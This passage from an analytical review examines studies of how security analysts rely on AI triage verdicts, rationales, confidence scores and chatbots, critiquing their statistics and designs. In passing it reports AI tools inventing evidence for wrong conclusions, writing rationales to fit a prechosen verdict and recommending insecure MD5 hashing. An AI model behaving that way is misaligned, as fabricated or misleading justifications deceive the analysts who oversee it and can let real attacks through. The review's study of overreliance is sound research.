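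### Which part of the output changed the decisions

The effect of the rationale alone is unknown because the analysts who could open it also, unlike the controls, saw a verdict, learned the agent's accuracy and had a different queue order. The third group had that same queue order but none of the other three, so comparing the two groups' errors would at least remove the effect of the order. The paper includes the third group in its productivity estimates but not in its table of errors.

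Analysts who saw the output spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the controls. Bono takes this as evidence that they weren't rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. But most of those emails were at the front of their queue, and people work more slowly on the first few items of an unfamiliar task, so the order may explain some of the extra time. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, timed people judging warnings from a code scanner. The median time fell from 5.1 minutes for the first warning in a block to 1.2 minutes for the fourth.

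The verdict and the accuracy statement probably influenced analysts more than the rationale did. The verdict was on the page where analysts entered their decision, while the rationale was in a separate file among the screenshots and message text. An analyst could see that the agent had called an email benign, recall that such verdicts were 95% correct, and move on without opening the file.

Bono made the errors by attaching the justification of a benign verdict to an attack of the same kind. This created no obvious conflict, so the justification can't have contained much that was specific to the harmless email. One of the paper's examples of a benign rationale cites consistent branding, an unsubscribe option and the absence of phishing evidence, all of which a careful attacker can imitate. If a rationale suits an attack about as well as it suits a harmless email, its likelihood ratio is close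 to 1.

The agent's own mistakes might be easier to spot than these, because Bono made sure that the borrowed text contained no obvious contradiction. The 46% may therefore be lower for the agent's own mistakes.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners, proposes an experiment to separate the effects of a model's reasoning, source citations and confidence indicators. Junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure while the researchers varied these features.

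### Four styles of explanation

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, varied only the style of explanation in a triage task. Rajhans works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation.

The first style was a confidence bar, and the second was a rationale of two or three sentences. The third was a counterfactual, which stated what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. The hybrid style showed the confidence bar and let participants open a rationale beneath it.

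| Explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Reported trust (0–100) | Changed their first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 77.9 | 23% |

Adding a rationale to a confidence bar appeared to raise accuracy by 17 points. That would be the best result for rationales in any experiment on security alerts, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

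The design can't detect overreliance. The paper does not report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong or how participants responded when they were. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation. Its "trust calibration" measure is a questionnaire score for how much participants trusted the system, which would also rise if a display made people trust wrong recommendations. The paper states that novices trusted the written rationales too much, but it gives no separate figures for them.

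The significance test for accuracy is also hard to believe. The paper reports an F statistic (the ratio of the differences between styles to random variation) of 18.4. Each person judged only four alerts per style, so a single alert moves a person's score by 25 points. With scores that coarse, averages like these would normally produce an F statistic of about 3.

Participants averaged less than 22 seconds per alert, compared with about two minutes per email in the Microsoft trial. In so little time, they were mostly judging what was on the screen. An experiment like this may identify a display easy to read, but it can't show whether people will open a log when they should.

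### Definitive wording

Tone might matter as much as the type of explanation. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* with 58 participants who had never worked as analysts. In the phishing task, 34 people classified three emails alone and three with a chatbot based on Llama 2. In the intrusion task, 24 people with a computer science background classified two samples of network traffic alone and then two with GPT-4.

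The researchers coded each chatbot answer in the phishing task as definitive or not. About half were definitive, such as "I can confidently say this is not a phishing email." People were more likely to follow definitive answers. The coefficient in a logistic regression was 1.57 (p = 0.026), so the odds of following the advice were $e^{1.57}$, or about 4.8, times as high. If people followed half of the tentative answers, they would follow about 83% of the definitive ones. The coefficient and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 19 for the odds ratio.

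Tariq and colleagues did not assign the wording at random, so their result is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted hedges. A chatbot may sound most certain about the most obvious emails, and people would agree with it on those regardless of its tone. The association between tone and agreement is still relevant to triage agents that give no confidence score.

The paper also warns that confident wrong answers led people astray, but it has few cases to go on.

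| Participant's response to the AI | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer although the AI was right | 8 | 6 |
| Replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one | 3 | 5 |

Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by 28 to 8, which suggests the advice helped overall. But harmful changes were rare partly because the AI was seldom wrong. In the intrusion task, 13% of its answers were wrong, which is consistent with six out of 48. If the count was six, participants whose first answer was right followed nearly every wrong answer they received. There were too few cases to tell whether definitive wording caused any of this.

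Overall performance improved with the AI's help. In the phishing task, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.81 to 0.84. In the intrusion task, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77, higher than the 0.67 that GPT-4 scored alone. However, everyone in the intrusion task worked without the AI first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

### A chatbot and a dashboard

A triage product can also let analysts question the model about its verdict. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with alerts about attacks on drone networks. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning, but the study did not require security experience. They reviewed 20 alerts that a conventional classifier had already judged, 14 correctly and six incorrectly.

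One group saw only the classifier's verdict. Another had a dashboard showing which features had influenced the verdict and how changing them would alter it. The third could get the same information by asking a chatbot based on Llama 3.1. The researchers chose alerts where the classifier's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

The paper reports how often participants agreed with the AI and how often they were right. If rejecting a wrong verdict counted as a right answer, readers can use these figures to work out how often participants accepted correct and incorrect verdicts.

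| Interface | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Margin (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 76% | 70% | 6 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 93% | 70% | 23 | 74% |
| Chatbot | 93% | 80% | 13 | 71% |

On these figures, both kinds of explanation helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The chatbot was worse than the dashboard only because people accepted more wrong verdicts with it. Participants still rated the chatbot slightly higher for usefulness, understanding and trust.

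Nguyen and colleagues are more worried about overreliance. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, participants kept the right answer on average 57% of the time with the verdict alone, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot. The researchers suggest that fluent answers made the AI's advice easier to accept without checking the evidence.

The explanation is plausible, but these percentages are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Chatbot users rejected about 20% of the wrong verdicts, which would be surprising if they abandoned nearly nine in ten of their right first answers. The averages could be misleading if some participants had few or no right first answers to abandon. There were only six wrong verdicts, and participants must have agreed with some of them from the start.

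Some of the test statistics are also about four times as large as expected from 57 people with these averages and spreads. That could happen if the analysis treated several results from the same person as independent. The drop from 57% would probably still be significant if this were corrected, but the difference between the dashboard and the chatbot might not be.

A security team choosing between the two interfaces therefore has only weak evidence that the chatbot is riskier. The study better supports showing people which features affected a verdict, at least when a conventional classifier makes the decision and software can calculate each feature's influence. A language model's written account of its own verdict is not guaranteed to identify the features that affected it.

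### The Cloud Security Alliance study

*Beyond the Hype* (2025), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is the largest of the other studies with security staff. It tested an agent from Dropzone AI, which supported the project. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) states that Dropzone had no influence on the research content. The release also quotes Dropzone's chief executive on how well the product did.

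The Cloud Security Alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience in SOC work and incident response to investigate two simulated alerts, either with an AI agent or by hand. One alert concerned unauthorized access to cloud storage and the other a series of failed logins. People with the agent finished the first investigation 45% faster and the second 61% faster. Their investigations also remained more thorough, with completeness scores falling by 16% between the two alerts, compared with 29% for people working by hand, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

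The accuracy results are less clear because two accounts of them differ. The press release reports improvements of 22% on the first alert and 29% on the second. Virtualization Review reports accuracy of 97% with the agent and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second, which are relative improvements of 13% and 5%. The two accounts may use different measures, since the study also scored answers against reference investigations written by experts.

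Neither account describes a case in which the agent was wrong. People in the study had to validate a malicious finding in escalated alerts, so someone who simply accepted a correct report would have done well. The study is good evidence that a working agent saves time, but it can't measure overreliance.

Both groups rated their confidence in their findings at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, which Virtualization Review reads as evidence against overreliance. But similar confidence doesn't show that people checked the agent's work, because an analyst who copied a correct report could be as sure of the answer as one who investigated the alert by hand. Testing whether the agent's users were too confident would require giving them some wrong reports and seeing whether their confidence fell.

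### Explaining warnings about code

Code scanners use fixed rules to find vulnerabilities and raise many false alarms, so developers have to decide whether each warning is real, a problem similar to triage. Johnson and colleagues compared two versions of a tool that uses a language model to explain these warnings. The older version worked from a short extract of code, while the newer one used an agent that read the project's code and the scanner's rule, and linked its explanation to the relevant lines.

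The 24 participants preferred the newer version, which scored 85.0 out of 100 for usability, compared with 77.3 for the older one. Of the 16 people whose activity the software logged with the newer version, 11 used its links to jump from the explanation to the code, 106 times in all.

Participants were not clearly better at telling real vulnerabilities from false alarms with the newer version. Their accuracy averaged 53% with it and 46% with the older one (p = 0.59), counting "unsure" as a wrong answer. Participants completed only 124 of the 240 planned decisions, and some sets of warnings were much harder than others, so the study could have missed a substantial effect. The newer version may have helped people suggest fixes. Coders rated 41% of the proposed fixes as correct with the newer version and 19% with the older one, a difference just short of significance.

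Trust in the explanations hardly changed, although the newer ones were easier to verify. In interviews, participants said that they based their trust on their own reading of the code and that the links helped them find it quickly. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that a good explanation makes an answer easier to check. A trust questionnaire may therefore not measure the benefit of easier verification.

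In an earlier study in the same paper, 20 people used screenshots to judge warnings from an explanation tool and an ordinary scanner. Thirteen preferred the tool with explanations, and they rated its explanations 4.24 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.45 for the scanner's. But they were no better at identifying real vulnerabilities. People who started with the explanation tool got 52% right with it and 56% with the scanner. Those who started with the scanner got 30% and 24%.

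Some of those explanations described false alarms as if they were real vulnerabilities. Johnson and colleagues attribute this partly to the fixed format, which asked the model to explain a vulnerability whether or not there was one. A triage agent could make the same mistake if it chooses a verdict first and then writes a rationale to match.

### Insecure advice and distrusted patches

*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 people worked with a version of ChatGPT that recommended MD5, an obsolete and insecure hashing algorithm. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame participants' overreliance on it. The paper also cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, in which those who used an OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their solutions as more secure.

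People can also be too suspicious of a language model's work. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between patches for security vulnerabilities. Some switched to the human-made patch, regardless of its technical merit, when the researchers attributed their first choice to a language model. An "AI-generated" label can therefore lead people to reject good work. The same people might not reject a triage verdict, because rejecting a patch only meant picking the other one, while rejecting a verdict means investigating the alert.

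Analysts seem to catch more errors when their task is to correct the text. In the Google study by Kramer and colleagues, analysts edited 75 incident summaries drafted by a model. They reported making at least moderate factual corrections to 44% of them, close to the 42% error rate in the earlier comparisons. This suggests that they were not simply accepting the drafts, although the 44% figure is self-reported. Two thirds of the study's analysts had more than ten years of experience.

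Correcting the drafts used up much of the time they might have saved. Editing a summary took 250 seconds on average and writing one from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 13 analysts who answered a survey afterwards, seven preferred to start from the model's draft and five preferred to work alone. One said that fixing a draft with invented facts took longer than writing a new summary would have.

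## What security practitioners say about scores and rationales

Most practitioners want to see reasons and evidence beside a verdict, and many would also like a score. They disagree about whether rationales or scores save work, and about whether a rationale makes a wrong verdict easier to spot or more convincing. People can't report their own miss rate, so the Microsoft trial is a better source on that. Interviews and forum posts cover what short experiments leave out, such as how carefully people check verdicts after months of use.

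### Scores and explanations before language models

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners about older machine-learning tools, which classify files or network traffic but don't write rationales. The researchers described four possible aids: the features that mattered most to the classification, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the relevant history of the file or address. Between 14 and 16 practitioners thought each aid would help, with the confidence score at 14. It is easy to approve of a feature one has only heard described, so these numbers are weak evidence for ranking the four.

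Six practitioners would use a score to judge whether the classification was right, but nobody mentioned using it to understand the attack. One manager suggested a policy of investigating by hand "anything below 70% certainty", and added that a score is easy to explain to executives. By the checking rule, leaving a benign verdict at 71% unread makes sense only if a missed attack is no worse than about three manual checks. Another manager had yet to find a tool whose alerts didn't need investigating, so a score could change the order in which that manager investigated alerts but not the number.

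Some participants worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Another thought that showing customers the evidence would "make our results more convincing", which helps a vendor whether or not the results are right.

### What analysts want on the screen

For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. The nine tier-1 analysts preferred a short summary, known signs of an attack such as a blacklisted domain, and a recommended next step. Tier-2 analysts wanted an explanation of how several alerts were connected. Tier-3 analysts, who hunt for hidden threats, wanted details of the model and its uncertainty, but there were only four of them.

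Under these preferences, the analysts who do most of the triage would get the least material for checking a verdict. A recommended action is also the riskiest part of such a display. One of Mink's participants thought that a general explanation was fairly safe to give, but that specific instructions could make matters worse if the tool was wrong.

Few of the interviewees were satisfied with a score alone. One SOC manager wanted to know how a percentage "was generated", for example which logs or past incidents a 92% confidence in a phishing verdict was based on. A SOC could show this and, separately, how many past verdicts at 92% were right. Few participants mentioned using the field for prediction uncertainty while working on a live alert. Yet the tier-1 display that Rastogi and colleagues propose opens with a threat score of 91 out of 100 and doesn't explain how the system calculated it.

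They also argue that trust rises with the amount of explanation up to a point and then falls. Their published ratings show only the rise, with trust averaging 4.8 out of 10 for explanations of low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The researchers assigned these ratings themselves from what people said and published only a selection, so trust may still fall with more detail. Several interviewees did say they would skip long explanations during triage.

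According to the paper's abstract, participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This would be an important finding about overreliance, but the only support for it in the rest of the paper is a remark by one analyst, who said that extra information that was 60% accurate could still save time almost 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong. This leaves out the harm done by the other 40%. Analysts also rarely find out that a benign verdict was wrong, so they may not learn much from experience.

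The paper also reports a comparison in a simulated SOC, but doesn't give the number of analysts. Average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes when explanations were adapted to the analyst's role, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. Full trust in a confident but wrong verdict would count as a match.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* draws on interviews with 25 practitioners in 17 organizations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Participants rated five risks of using language models, and in almost every interview they rated over-reliance highest, mainly because it could let an attack through. One security chief summed up the change by saying, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

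Mink's participants complained mostly about false alarms. The difference probably comes from the tools' purposes. A detection tool's false alarms constantly add to an analyst's queue, which is a nuisance, but a triage model can remove a real attack from the queue, and then nobody sees the mistake.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the five risks and defined them for the participants. Attacks on the model itself were not on the list, but many participants raised them unprompted. Only seven of the 25 participants were SOC analysts, and three of those used language models about once a month. The others were engineers, managers and red teamers, who test defenses by attacking them.

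A SOC manager predicted how over-reliance might develop. People find that the model works, skip a review because it's easier, and keep skipping reviews until the model makes the decisions without anyone having agreed to that. A few participants admitted that they didn't always verify outputs, and the true number may be higher, since people tend to overstate how carefully they check. Hour-long experiments are too short to test the manager's prediction. In the one that tracked reliance from trial to trial, reliance was high from the start and hardly grew.

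Most participants wanted models to risk false alarms rather than miss attacks, and to leave the final decision to a person. This preference fits the serious harm a missed attack can do, but the extra alarms take up analysts' time. The same participants named time pressure as a cause of over-reliance, so a model that raises too many alarms could make analysts more likely to accept its verdicts carelessly.

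### Reasons, sources and local facts

Many participants in the same study wanted the model's reasoning and sources so they could check a verdict. One security engineer wanted to check the facts behind a decision and ask whether it made sense. Two others doubted this would help. An analyst warned that "source citations are not always reliable", and an engineer had noticed that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

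Both sides could be right about different alerts. Sources help when the analyst opens them and they are relevant to the question. If arguments for wrong verdicts read about as well as arguments for right ones, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a good argument is little evidence that the verdict is correct. The study lists confidence indicators among the safeguards participants mentioned but doesn't report how many people wanted one.

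One SOC's experience shows why reasoning may not be enough. Its model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because large encrypted transfers at night fit the usual description. A rationale could have accurately cited the transfers' size, encryption and timing, but the model didn't have the backup schedule, which showed that they were routine.

Participants in all three interview studies wanted explanations to draw on information from their own organization. Mink's participants wanted similar cases from their own network, preferably recent ones. Rastogi's had more trust in explanations that referred to past incidents or to what was normal in their organization. Such facts are useful in a rationale because an analyst can look them up. However, most SOCs in the 2026 interviews were not yet supplying them. Nearly everyone proposed retrieval-augmented generation, in which software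 finds relevant documents and passes them to the model, but only one participant reported using it.

Practitioners also disagreed about who benefits. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought models are most useful to junior staff. If both are right, junior staff gain the most from a rationale but cannot reliably tell when it is wrong.

### Whether checking saves any time

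In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. They sorted the opinions by subject.

| Subject | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |

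Only 58 of the 892 posts expressed an opinion on reliability, and people seldom post to say that a tool gave the right answer, so the reliability figures don't mean that 95% of users find the tools unreliable. The table does show that many posters value the speed of these tools but don't want to leave them unsupervised.

Some complaints concern rationales directly. One poster described a tool that invented evidence to support a wrong conclusion.

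Ten posts described the work of checking and correcting outputs. One poster's team had replaced its automation software with a language-model workflow and now spent almost four times as much effort correcting the model as handling incidents. Another poster had to fix the filtering patterns a model wrote for a firewall and wasn't sure that using it had saved any time.

At the other extreme, a poster who claimed to be a senior analyst reported that average triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two. The team let the model analyze alerts but not act on them, and the poster advised readers to trust but verify. If the two minutes include verification, the analysts can't be doing much more than reading the summary and perhaps opening a log or two. The two accounts may therefore differ partly in how much each team checks, as well as in how good its tool is.

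How much practitioners let the model do depended on the possible harm. Most used it as an adviser or approved its proposals before they took effect. One team let it handle noisy, low-impact alerts and reviewed only the outliers. Under the checking rule, this is sensible if those alerts really are low-impact, but no one would review alerts from an attacker who stays within the usual pattern. Only five posts described fully automatic handling, including one from a self-described security chief whose system could isolate machines and disable accounts by itself.

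Eighteen posts praised the tools for removing false alarms, and one poster was pleased that half a million alerts and events a month had become one to three relevant alerts a day. These reports are hard to interpret because an analyst would see the same short queue whether the tool closed only harmless alerts or also closed a few attacks.

Forum posts have other weaknesses as evidence. Nath and colleagues could not verify the posters' jobs, and one person may have written several posts. Their collection also ends in September 2025, so it can't reflect experience with the models now in use.

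Nath and colleagues recommend that tools show how reliable they are on the specific task, because general warnings seem to do little. They cite a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, in which warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes barely affected how credible its answers seemed. One of Mink's participants had proposed a similar warning.

The value of a quick verdict also depends on what would otherwise happen to the alert. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 55% of security alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organizations fully investigated every alert. If nobody would have opened an alert, wrongly calling it benign does no additional harm, and correctly calling it malicious is a gain. But Dropzone sells an agent that investigates alerts, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large backlog. The survey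 also found that 39% of respondents use AI in full production, but that figure doesn't measure whether the AI's verdicts are right.

### What analysts ask a model

Records of use avoid some of the problems of self-report. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over the ten months ending in March 2024. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that the two main themes were understanding, analyzing or writing commands, at about 31% of the queries, and writing and editing text, at 22%. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the important decisions themselves. *AI cybersecurity study*, an account by the Australian research agency CSIRO, likewise says that analysts prefer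 evidence and context to support their own decisions.

eSentire's setup of the model may explain part of this. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to the company's security systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command that an analyst pasted in, but it could not investigate the alert. Analysts have little reason to ask such a tool for a verdict. The study therefore doesn't show that they would ignore a verdict from an agent that had searched the logs.

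An explanation can also serve as a verdict. Suppose an analyst asks what a command does and GPT-4 describes it as routine maintenance. The analyst may close the alert based on that answer without asking whether the command was malicious. If the description is wrong, this is overreliance, but in the query log it looks like a request for information.

A few heavy users also sent a large share of the queries, and participation was voluntary. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and analysts' own accounts of their experience. Observing analysts could reveal behavior that queries don't record, such as whether an analyst opens the log behind an answer. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked as analysts in a SOC while watching how colleagues used an AI assistant the researchers had built.

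### Records of overrides

A deployed triage product could record how often analysts overrule the model at each level of confidence, which would be more useful than opinions. None of these studies reports such figures. The eSentire data contain questions rather than verdicts that someone accepted or rejected, and the interviews and forum posts include no counts of overrides.

Override rates would also need to be reported with the correct verdicts. If analysts overrule 10 of 1,000 high-confidence benign verdicts, the override rate is 1% whether or not they were right to do so. They may have caught all of the model's errors, caught 10 of 30 and missed 20 attacks, or overruled 10 correct verdicts and only added work.

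A low override rate for high-confidence verdicts could mean that the score is accurate or that it discourages analysts from checking the verdicts. Verdicts that the software closes by itself would not appear in the override log, because no analyst could overrule them.
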